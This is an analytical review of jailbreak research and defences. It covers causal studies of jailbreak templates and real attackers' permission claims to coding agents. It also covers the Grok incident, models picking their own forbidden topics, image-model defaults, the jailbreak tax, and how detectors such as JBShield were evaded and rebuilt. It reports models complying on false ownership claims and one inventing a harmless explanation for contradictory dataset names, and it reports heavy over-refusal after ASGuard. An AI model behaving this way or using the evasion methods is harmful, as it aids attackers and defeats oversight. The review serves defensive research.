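In Llama, the researchers traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4. The small rise in refusals is weak evidence that the change was selective, because only 14% of Llama's answers to the harmless prompts had been useful before it, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of usefulness. Copying the heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. The heads seem to contribute to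 the scenario's effect but not to turn refusal off by themselves. Most of the test requests had also appeared in the researchers' earlier analyses, so the test was not fully independent.

### Learning causes from a collection of jailbreaks

Four wrappers are a small sample of the jailbreak prompts people use. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, covered more of them by inserting 50 harmful requests into 100 templates. They sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They sorted the templates into three families:

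| Family | What the template does |
|---|---|
| Encryption | Disguises the text, for example by substituting or scrambling characters |
| Hijacking | Changes the task or viewpoint, dictates the form of the answer or introduces false facts |
| Setting | Assigns an identity, principles or circumstances |

The personas and scenarios in the role-play experiment belong mainly to the setting family, while the suffixes overlap with hijacking. Encryption often changes how the request itself is written, so it isn't always part of the wrapper.

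Pan and colleagues labelled every prompt with 37 features. They calculated some, such as the template's length, with simple rules and used GPT-4o to judge others, such as whether the prompt described a positive character. Their system, Causal Analyst, uses a language model and a second neural network to predict the type of response and learn a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It found that the direct causes of harmful answers include a positive character, the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information. These roughly match the persona, suffix and scenario, so the two studies identify similar parts of a prompt.

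Learning causes from such data requires strong assumptions. A typical method assumes that the data include every important common cause of the features and the outcome, that no causes run in a circle, and that opposite effects don't happen to cancel out and hide a causal link.

The first assumption is hard to defend for jailbreaks because their writers don't choose features at random. A skilled writer may combine a heroic character, a long background and detailed instructions in one prompt, copying the mix from earlier prompts that worked. Any feature common in skilled writers' prompts will then correlate with success, even if it has no effect.

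The role-play experiment shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a collection contained only bare requests and requests in the full wrapper of persona, scenario and suffix. Prompts with a persona would produce harmful compliance 66 percentage points more often than prompts without one. But adding the persona to a bare request raises the rate by 4 points, and adding it to a request that already has the scenario and suffix raises it by 14. No statistical method could recover these two effects from the collection, because the persona would never appear without the scenario and suffix.

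The 35,000 attempts use only 100 templates, each appearing in 350 attempts. Most of the 37 features describe the template, so for telling the features' effects apart, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 35,000.

Some of the learned arrows are also hard to interpret as causes. One path runs from the type of encryption to the richness of the vocabulary, then to the amount of background, and then to a harmful answer, but a writer can use richer vocabulary without adding background. The same five features are listed as the main direct causes of both harmful answers and warnings, and four of them are also listed for refusals. A feature could make one response more likely and another less likely, but the lists don't show the direction of each effect.

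Pan and colleagues checked the graph by training another model on data with the responses shuffled. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, which they take as evidence that the original graph captures real causes. However, shuffling also destroys ordinary correlations, so a method that found only correlations would pass the same test.

They also had a model rewrite prompts to strengthen the features identified as causes. This is better evidence because it changes the prompts and measures the result. On their own test prompts, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 28.0% for a Qwen model but only from 14.3% to 15.1% for Llama 3. On TwinBreak, a public benchmark, it rose from 11.0% to 26.8% for Baichuan2. Padding the prompts to a similar length raised the rate by at most one percentage point for Qwen and slightly lowered it for Llama 3, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

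This still doesn't show that the graph contains the right features. The rewriter was trained to turn weakened jailbreak prompts back into the originals, so it might have improved prompts in ways unrelated to the labelled causes. In one example, when instructed to increase the number of task steps, it added an instruction about how the answer should end. A fairer test would compare these results with those from strengthening features that the graph did not mark as causes.

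Controlled ablation avoids most of these problems because the researcher decides which parts each prompt contains. When one part changes, the request and the other parts stay the same, so a skilled writer's habits can't explain a difference in the outputs. However, the results apply only to the wrappers tested. Researchers can use collections like Pan and colleagues' to choose which features to test, then measure their effects with ablation.

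### Plain claims of permission

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes prompts that real attackers used. It draws on logs from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The hackers had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no elaborate encoding. Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described their work as a security competition or as part of a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay people to report weaknesses. One fraudster used the model's persistent memory to save a claim that all targets were approved, so the claim applied to every later session.

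In one case, an operator of a bulk email system wanted to send a message about an account update to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that many recipients had no account and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that these people were former users of the site. The model accepted this without evidence, dropped its ethical objection and made up a harmless explanation for dataset names that contradicted the claim.

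Single permission words did not lower refusal in the earlier experiment, but the attackers made specific claims that addressed the most obvious objection to their requests. Whether a security test is legitimate depends on who owns the system, so a model that accepts a false claim of ownership may be applying a sensible rule to false information rather than losing its tendency to refuse.

Some attackers avoided refusals by splitting a harmful project into small, innocent-looking tasks. One group also used neutral verbs in its instructions. If no single request looks harmful, the model may not refuse, and the attacker then doesn't need a wrapper.

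Claiming to have permission didn't always work. One user said he was testing the defences of his home network and got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model later objected repeatedly, even though he insisted that the devices involved were his own virtual machines. Another attacker met resistance and switched to a model without safety restrictions. In other sessions, models asked for written proof of permission but sometimes complied after the user repeated that the work was for a bug bounty.

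Talos' examples show what attackers tried, but not how much the claims mattered. The analysis gives no success rates for prompts with and without the claims, and a coding model might have completed many of the same tasks without them. The logs also come only from attackers careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use different methods.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The wording of an operator's own instructions can also weaken a model's safeguards when nobody intends a jailbreak. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally restored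 old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours.

xAI said that it had run several ablations to find the lines responsible. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced its statement on his blog (Willison (2025)). It identifies three instructions:

- to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people who are politically correct
- to reflect the tone, context and language of the post
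- to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating information from the post

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make its replies engaging. It said the instruction to match a post's tone made Grok follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. If xAI is right, the instructions weakened the safeguards, and users' posts supplied some of the hateful content.

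Removing lines and observing the effect is a good way to test this, and xAI had access to the exact model and prompt. But the company had an interest in blaming a few lines that it could delete, and those lines could have had this effect only on a model already capable of producing such posts. In its statement, xAI didn't report how often each version of the prompt produced them, so it is unclear whether any one line would have been enough or whether the lines had most of their effect in combination, like the parts of a role-play wrapper.

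## What decides the content when the prompt does not name it?

The request usually names the content of an answer. If no part of the prompt does, the content can come from hints in the wording or from the model's defaults, meaning what it tends to produce when the prompt leaves the choice open. These defaults come from the model's training data and later tuning.

Suppose someone has got the cooking assistant to stop refusing. A request for a pancake recipe names the content, and a request for something flat to fry on Shrove Tuesday hints at it. A request for any recipe the assistant isn't supposed to share leaves open whether it gives pancakes or waffles. If the assistant answers that last request with pancakes nine times out of ten, pancakes are its default.

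A hint is harder to tell from a default when a word has associations that the model has learned but most people don't share. A workable rule is to ask people what they expect from the prompt, then count content as hinted if they expect it and as a default if the model produces it much more often than they expect.

Hints and defaults both affect the content factor, which can be written as an average over the scenes s that the prompt might describe:

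P(y | x, comply) = Σ P(s | x, comply) × P(y | s)

A hint makes some scenes more likely and others less likely. The model's defaults determine how likely each scene is without a hint, and what the model puts in it. Suppose a missing photo could be a family snapshot or something disturbing, and a model draws violence in 1% of snapshots and 60% of disturbing pictures. If a hint raises the chance of a disturbing scene from 10% to 70%, the chance of violence rises from 7% to 42%. If the model drew violence in only 20% of disturbing pictures, the same hint would raise the chance of violence from 3% to 14%.

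### Models that chose their own forbidden topics

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025) tested a single prompt that asked for forbidden material without naming a topic, so each model had to pick its own. The researchers ran the prompt 100 times on each model, asking for ten unsafe answers each time. Most of the leading models of the time, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, gave at least one unsafe answer in more than 90 runs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted, but they also refused many harmless questions when the researchers removed the unsafe part of the prompt.

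A safety classifier sorted the unsafe answers into 14 topics. Non-violent crimes dominated every model's unsafe answers, and indiscriminate weapons, which can kill many people at once, were also common. The mix of topics differed little between companies or between versions of the same model, although Google's Gemini models covered a wider range.

The researchers then took a topic that each of three models had almost never chosen and named it in the prompt:

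| Model | Topic | Unsafe answers on this topic, no topic named | Unsafe answers on this topic, topic named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Self-harm | 1 of 853 | 67 of 69 |
| Grok 4 | Elections | 0 of 752 | 77 of 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Sex crimes | 0 of 601 | 27 of 57 |

The researchers asked for 1,000 unsafe answers without naming a topic and 100 with a topic named. Naming the topic greatly changed the content but had no consistent effect on compliance, which fell from 85% to 69% for GPT-4.1, rose from 75% to 94% for Grok 4 and fell from 60% to 57% for Claude Opus 4.1. The results also show that a topic can be missing from the answers a model gives by default even though the model readily writes about it when asked.

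Guo and colleagues leave open whether the models' choices reflect their reasoning, the frequency of such material in their training data, or the harmful material that exists in the real world. Part of the pattern may come from the breadth of the classifier's categories. "Non-violent crimes" covers fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking, while "elections" is much narrower. A model that picked evenly from a long list of forbidden questions would still choose non-violent crime far more often than elections.

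The models may also have given stock examples, as people often say "robin" when asked to name a bird. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including text about what chatbots refuse, so the models' stock examples should be similar. This would explain why the topics varied so little between companies, even if no model has a preference for crime.

### Inappropriate pictures from inoffensive words

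Early evidence for images comes from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, gathered them by searching a public gallery for 26 keywords related to violence, sexual content and five other themes. A toxic-language detector flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, but when Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images from each prompt, image classifiers flagged 39% of the images. A prompt's toxicity score was only weakly related to how inappropriate its images were.

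The classifiers wrongly flagged roughly 9% of appropriate images. If they missed no inappropriate images, the true share of such images would be (0.39 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 33%.

This is still a high rate, but it doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. The gallery's search matched keywords to pictures rather than prompts, so the researchers selected prompts that had already produced pictures close to the theme. A prompt with a low toxicity score can also still hint at the content, because the tool measures abusive language, and someone can describe a massacre without being abusive. I2P therefore mixes named, hinted and default content, and it mainly shows that offensive words in a prompt are a poor predictor of whether the picture will be offensive.

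A smaller experiment from the same paper isolates a default much better. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a nationality followed by the word "body", for 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. The word "body" may hint at nudity, but it was in every prompt, so it can't explain the difference between countries.

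The training data can probably decide content that the prompt does not name. Among the 100 training images that most closely matched "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data, showed a weaker form of the same bias. But that version also used a different text encoder, so the filter may not explain the whole reduction.

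Newer generators still have this problem. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX, although some of their printed examples explicitly mention gore.

Naming harmful content in a prompt doesn't guarantee it either. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) had people rate 1,500 images that modern generators made from openly unsafe prompts. They judged the images harmful for 89.2% of the gore prompts, 47.6% of the sexual prompts and 34.5% of the self-harm prompts. The harmful images from self-harm prompts mostly showed graphic violence, so even there the models seem to have partly substituted other content for what the prompt named.

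### Changing an image model's training data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator repeatedly, changing only the training images, to find where its defaults come from. Comparing existing generators can't show this because they differ in many ways at once. The researchers then made 10,000 images with each version, using 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts.

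| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Training the image generator on more unsafe images led to more unsafe output, but only for suggestive prompts meant to produce it. For those prompts, the share of unsafe images rose from about 18% to 29%. For safe prompts, it was about 1% in every version of the generator, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the change.

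When Friedrich and colleagues tested the version trained on 1.2% unsafe images, 20.6% of its output was unsafe. Nine in ten of the test prompts were written to elicit unsafe images, and nothing similar is true of the training set, so their description of the result as a 17-fold amplification is misleading. With safe prompts, the unsafe share of the output was close to the share in the training data.

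The proportion of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a set of one million, but 20.6% in a set of nearly eight million.

Removing every unsafe image from the training set still left 16.6% of the output unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They attribute most of the remaining unsafe output to the generator's ability to combine concepts, which supports the reader who made that point about Mindgard's pictures. A text encoder trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%, which suggests that how the system interprets the words also contributes to unsafe output.

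Later tuning can also change the defaults unintentionally. Further training on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points in the version that had started with no unsafe images.

### What the model has to know already

Language models can also combine what they have learned, but they can't easily guess specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

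The researchers gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Such tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original version of this one, always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, while random guessing would give 25%. They therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects had not fallen.

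Optimised strings and sample questions with answers did little to recover the missing knowledge on this test. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant material. But they could use the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it in the prompt.

These models had no refusal training, so this tested their knowledge rather than jailbreaking. Still, it shows that overriding a refusal can release only what the model has learned or can work out, and anything else has to be in the prompt. Filtering probably worked better here than it did for images because a laboratory technique depends on particular facts, while an image generator can assemble a violent scene from a person, a knife and some red liquid.

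### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak may make a model's answer worse than the one it could otherwise give. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes an attempt to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for harmful requests to GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. The answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The success rates from the translation experiments therefore probably overstate how much usable harmful content GPT-4 produced.

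Two experiments in the paper separate the quality of an answer from the model's willingness to give one. In the first, the researchers applied 37 jailbreak methods to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training. In the second, they applied the same methods to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreaks. The methods that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to reduce quality the most.

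Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The formula counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so it measures a change in the content factor. The researchers needed questions with known answers, so they made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions and then jailbroke the models. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. One jailbreak had a tax of 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. Other methods had almost no tax, and a method's success at overcoming refusal didn't predict its tax.

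The methods that lowered accuracy the most used another model to rewrite the prompt, so some of the wrong answers may have been answers to a garbled question. In that case, the wording would still have affected the content, but this would not mean that jailbreaking had made the model less capable.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama models, but more recent results suggest that it is smaller for stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort. For the strongest jailbreak they tested, the tax on Opus 4.6 was 2%.

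Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the text into a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. These failures explain much of the difference between models. The tax was also higher on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly tested recall (12.0%). Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result for each jailbreak, so their figures apply more to a persistent attacker than to a casual one.

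A wrapper can change whether the strongest models comply while barely reducing the quality of their answers. But every prompt in these tests contained the question, so the tests provide little evidence about content that nobody requested. Such content has no correct answer to compare it with.

### Separating a hint from the rest of the prompt

Researchers can study unrequested content by counting how often it appears. Suppose they want to know whether an apology for a missing photo's content leads to violent pictures. They write one prompt with the apology and an identical one without it. A neutral control asks for any photograph, with no missing file and no apology. They run each prompt 100 times, and someone who can't see the prompts labels the pictures. These are invented results:

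| Prompt | Pictures produced | Violent pictures | Violent share of pictures produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Without the hint | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Neutral control | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The control produces 1 violent picture per 100 runs. The prompt without the hint produces 14 more, and adding the hint produces another 45. The 95% margins of error for these increases are about 7 and 12 points, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain either one.

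The hint made violent pictures four times as common, mostly because the model complied more often. It produced a picture 2.7 times as often, and each picture was 1.5 times as likely to be violent. The rest of the prompt made the model much less likely to produce a picture than the control did, but half of the pictures it did produce were violent. The figure of 14 points therefore greatly understates how much the rest of the prompt affected content.

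The split between 45 and 14 depends on the order of comparison, as it does with the parts of a wrapper. If adding the apology to the neutral control gave 6 violent pictures, the apology would add only 5 points in that comparison.

### Comparing several models

One model's results can't show whether the 14 points come from something the words imply or from that model's own defaults. Suppose the researchers repeat the test with two more models:

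| Model | Violent pictures, control | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 55 |
| C | 1 | 14 | 17 |

The hint has a large effect in models A and B, so more than one system probably associates it with violence. Without the hint, B produces almost no violence, so the remaining words are not enough by themselves, and something about A and C must contribute. The hint has little effect in C, perhaps because a filter blocks the most violent pictures or because C doesn't associate apologies with violence.

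Even if all three models gave the same results, the wording might not be the whole explanation, because models trained on similar data can share a default. Asking people to describe the missing photo would help separate the two causes. If few people imagined violence but every model drew it, a shared default would explain the results better than the wording. The best test would compare models that differ only in their training data, like those of Friedrich and colleagues, but outsiders can't arrange this for ChatGPT or Grok.

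### Hidden character or implied scene?

Mindgard wrote that ChatGPT had produced its images of its own volition. Guo and colleagues called their jailbreak "involuntary" because, when they asked a leading model for its thoughts on the prompt, it identified a jailbreak attempt but still produced unsafe answers. The two descriptions attribute opposite states of mind to models that behaved similarly. Recognising a jailbreak and complying anyway also fits disconnection, which doesn't require the model to be either willing or unwilling.

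Both descriptions suggest that unrequested content reveals something about what a model is really like. A simpler account, which makes different predictions, is that the model uses associations from its training to complete whatever scene the prompt implies.

Three findings count against the idea that models have a hidden attraction to violence. Such an attraction should sometimes produce violence when the prompt gives no reason for it, but in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, unsafe images stayed at about 1% for safe prompts, even in the version with the most unsafe training data. It should also differ between models from different companies, but language models mostly chose the same forbidden topics. And when Guo and colleagues named another topic, the models largely switched to it.

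The model may still have a tendency that only certain prompts bring out. To test for one, researchers could keep the missing photo but change the hint to suggest a different scene, such as by saying that the picture shows the user's grandparents at their wedding. If the model completes the scene the prompt implies, it should draw a wedding. If violent pictures remained common, the implied scene could not explain them.

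Even then, "character" might be the wrong word. Stable Diffusion had a strong tendency to draw nude bodies for Japan, and no hint that most people would recognise explained it. But the researchers found the same imbalance in its training images, and a model can reproduce an imbalance in its data without having any attitude towards what it draws.

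## Should safeguards judge the prompt, the model's internal state or the output?

A safeguard can check the prompt before the model answers, monitor or change the model's hidden states, or check the output. Only an output check can examine harmful content that the prompt never named. But an output can be hard to judge without the prompt, and the most convincing results so far come from a system that checks both and also uses the hidden states.

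### Filters on the prompt

The simplest filter blocks prompts that contain certain words or match a known jailbreak. It takes almost no computation, but it misses rewordings. Many different wrappers can make a model comply, so blocking one leaves the others, and slightly altered versions of Mindgard's photo prompt still worked after OpenAI's fix. Some wrappers also use the same words as honest requests, as when a criminal claims to own a network and writes what its real owner would write.

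Such filters also block harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the word-ranking study suggests that giving each word a fixed weight would not solve this.

Perplexity filters look for unnatural text instead of particular words. A language model assigns a probability to each of the prompt's n tokens, and the filter calculates

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Optimised strings look like gibberish and have far higher perplexity than normal text, but a role-play scene reads like ordinary prose.

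SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and combines the model's responses to them. A few changes tend to break an optimised string because it depends on its exact tokens. The defence may work less well against a jailbreak written as a story, which still makes sense with a few typing errors.

Chen and colleagues tested both defences on six open models from 2023. They measured each defence's AUC, the chance that the defence scores a randomly chosen jailbreak prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

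| Kind of jailbreak | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text evolved by an algorithm | 0.70–0.82 | 0.51–0.84 |
| Handwritten, using competing objectives | 0.49–0.53 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Handwritten, using unusual forms of text | 0.68–0.69 | 0.67–0.82 |
| Cipher | 0.01–0.03 | 0.50–0.91 |

The perplexity filter was useless against handwritten prompts that exploit competing objectives. It did even worse against cipher prompts, which nearly always scored as less suspicious than benign ones because they follow a fixed, predictable format. Reversing the filter would catch cipher prompts but let gibberish through.

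SmoothLLM needed ten extra runs per prompt and took about four times as long as normal use. Randomly changing characters in the prompt also led OLMo to answer some harmful requests that it had otherwise refused.

A third defence, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt and checks the shortened versions. If a wrapper hides an openly harmful request, one of those versions should expose it. However, this can't expose a harmful request that the attacker has reworded, or harmful content that the prompt doesn't name. Deletion can also make a harmless question look dangerous, for example by removing "a Python process" from a question about how to kill one. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), attackers can get around perplexity filters, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check by writing fluent jailbreaks.

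### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues' own detector uses the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. They found that this confidence is often lower after a jailbreak prompt than after a benign one, perhaps because the jailbreak prompt pulls the model towards both answering and refusing. The detector places a short instruction before the prompt and flags the prompt if the probability of the most likely first token falls below a threshold.

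Before comparing probabilities, the detector adjusts the temperature, because some models are almost certain of their first token whatever the prompt. The adjustment can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens the raw scores 10, 9 and 1 after one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 after another. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 73% after the first prompt and 79% after the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 62% and 58%, so the second prompt now looks more suspicious.

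Across the same models and jailbreaks, the detector's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.99. It added two seconds to a test that normally took 394 seconds, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway. Without the added instruction, the method sometimes failed. On Vicuna 13B, the evolved prompts made the model more confident than benign prompts did, and the AUC fell to 0.05.

The detector also failed against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. Strings optimised to defeat both lowered its AUC on Vicuna 7B to 0.48, no better than guessing. Strings optimised on two other models and then used on Vicuna were much easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.9. Keeping the model and detector secret would therefore help, though an attacker might still get past the detector by trial and error.

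The benign prompts came from ordinary conversations and standard test questions, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a harmless question full of alarming words. The detector might also work poorly for reasoning models that begin almost every answer with "Okay", since they may be equally confident in that first word whether or not they go on to refuse.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

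JBShield checks hidden states for two signals. The toxic signal indicates a harmful request, and the jailbreak signal indicates wording typical of a known type of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both signals are strong enough. Requiring both is a sensible way to limit false alarms, because an alarming word might trigger the toxic signal and a harmless role-play prompt might trigger the jailbreak signal. But it also means an attacker has to suppress only one signal to avoid being flagged.

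The JBShield paper reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings, even when the attacker tried to weaken the toxic signal. Derya and Sunar retested JBShield on Llama 3 8B, using an algorithm that searched for strings to add to 100 harmful requests. Strings optimised only to weaken refusal produced an undetected harmful answer for just 6 requests, because JBShield usually detected the toxic signal. Strings optimised only to lower the toxic signal succeeded for 47.

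Derya and Sunar report a success rate of 53.4% for combining the two aims, compared with 50% for lowering the toxic signal alone. However, these percentages exclude requests for which the search failed to produce a string. Each attack succeeded for 47 of the 100 requests, so the results don't support their claim that an attacker needs both aims.

Lowering the toxic signal was enough by itself, which is some evidence for concealment. But this signal, like the refusal direction, may mix harm with refusal.

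JBShield can also adjust the model's hidden states to make its responses safer. With this adjustment, the combined attack's success rate fell to 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't fix the weakness, and success rates against the recalibrated detector ranged from 44% to 64%.

The attack did leave traces in other layers. At layer 18, where the algorithm had optimised the strings, the hidden states were about halfway between those for harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, they had moved back towards the harmful ones. Derya and Sunar built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), to find such inconsistencies. It measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then calculates the distance

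d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where f holds the prompt's 15 numbers, μ holds the averages for a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. If a number typically varies by 0.1, a difference of 0.3 counts as three units, but if it typically varies by 0.3, the same difference counts as one. RTV calculates the distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of openly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It leaves openly harmful prompts for the model to refuse.

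With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 strings from the attack on JBShield. With it set for 1%, RTV caught 81% of them. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a popular chatbot. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak of this kind, then among a million prompts the stricter setting would catch about 810 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 10,000 other prompts.

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that weakening refusal moves the hidden states away from the harmless pattern that the string has to imitate. They stopped each search after 600 steps, so a longer search might succeed more often.

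Fluent rewording was a bigger problem. At the 5% setting, RTV caught every test prompt translated into Zulu but only 58% of those that another model had repeatedly reworded. Chua and colleagues found that this kind of rewording suppresses the harm direction in a similar model, which may explain why RTV misses many of these prompts. JBShield caught 77% of the reworded prompts, but it requires examples of each type of jailbreak and advance knowledge of which type to expect. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model.

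### Repairing one weakness

A developer can also change the model so that a particular kind of wording no longer works. Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried this in *ASGUARD* for harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. They used activation patching to find attention heads that were important when the rephrasing succeeded but not when it failed. Zeroing those heads lowered the success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points.

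Their full method, ASGuard, goes further. It learns how much to strengthen or weaken different parts of each head's output, trains the model to refuse while those adjustments are in place, and then removes them. The idea is to teach the model a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads. Park and colleagues tried 20 rephrasings of each of 100 harmful requests, and used the hard subset of OR-Bench to measure refusals of harmless prompts:

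| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

ASGuard made all four models much more likely to refuse harmless prompts, although Park and colleagues describe the repair as surgical. For Llama, ordinary training on past-tense refusals gave a similar trade-off. With few examples, 21% of the jailbreaks succeeded and the model refused 51% of the harmless prompts. With more examples, the figures were 3% and 80%. ASGuard's result is only slightly better than one would expect from a mixture of the two.

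The repaired Llama model also resisted two other kinds of jailbreak. Their success rate fell from 15% to 1% for optimised strings and from 30% to 15% for requests rewritten in logical form. A model that refuses two-thirds of difficult harmless prompts would resist most attacks better anyway, so these drops might not mean that the repair generalises. ASGuard had little effect on the models' general knowledge, so its main drawback is over-refusal.

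### Training the model to give safe answers

OpenAI's safe-completions training, introduced with GPT-5, rewards answers for being both safe and helpful. This should make the prompt's wording matter less, because dangerous instructions are equally dangerous however the question was phrased. When asked an engineering-style question about pyrotechnics, o3 gave technical details, while GPT-5 withheld them and suggested safer ways to help.

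The prompt still matters under this approach. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, but it should also refuse to give even general information if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, taking four answers to each. GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often when the user's intent was unclear, and 10 points more often when the prompt was malicious. Its unsafe answers were usually less harmful than o3's. On a separate set of prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

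Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, Yuan and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the answers safe with the new training and 87% with the old. For helpfulness, they preferred the new version 53% of the time and the old one 30%. The new training seems to have improved helpfulness more than safety. These tests used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so they don't show how well the training withstands an attacker who keeps searching for a weakness.

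Answers that give only general information can also be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on prompts that could have a good or a bad purpose. On average, 58% of the answers that stayed general but kept to the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. General explanations can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. When the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help, 19% of its answers were unsafe.

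The researchers also showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had earlier given unsafe details. This resembles disconnection, although the experiment measured the model's written answers, not its hidden states.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

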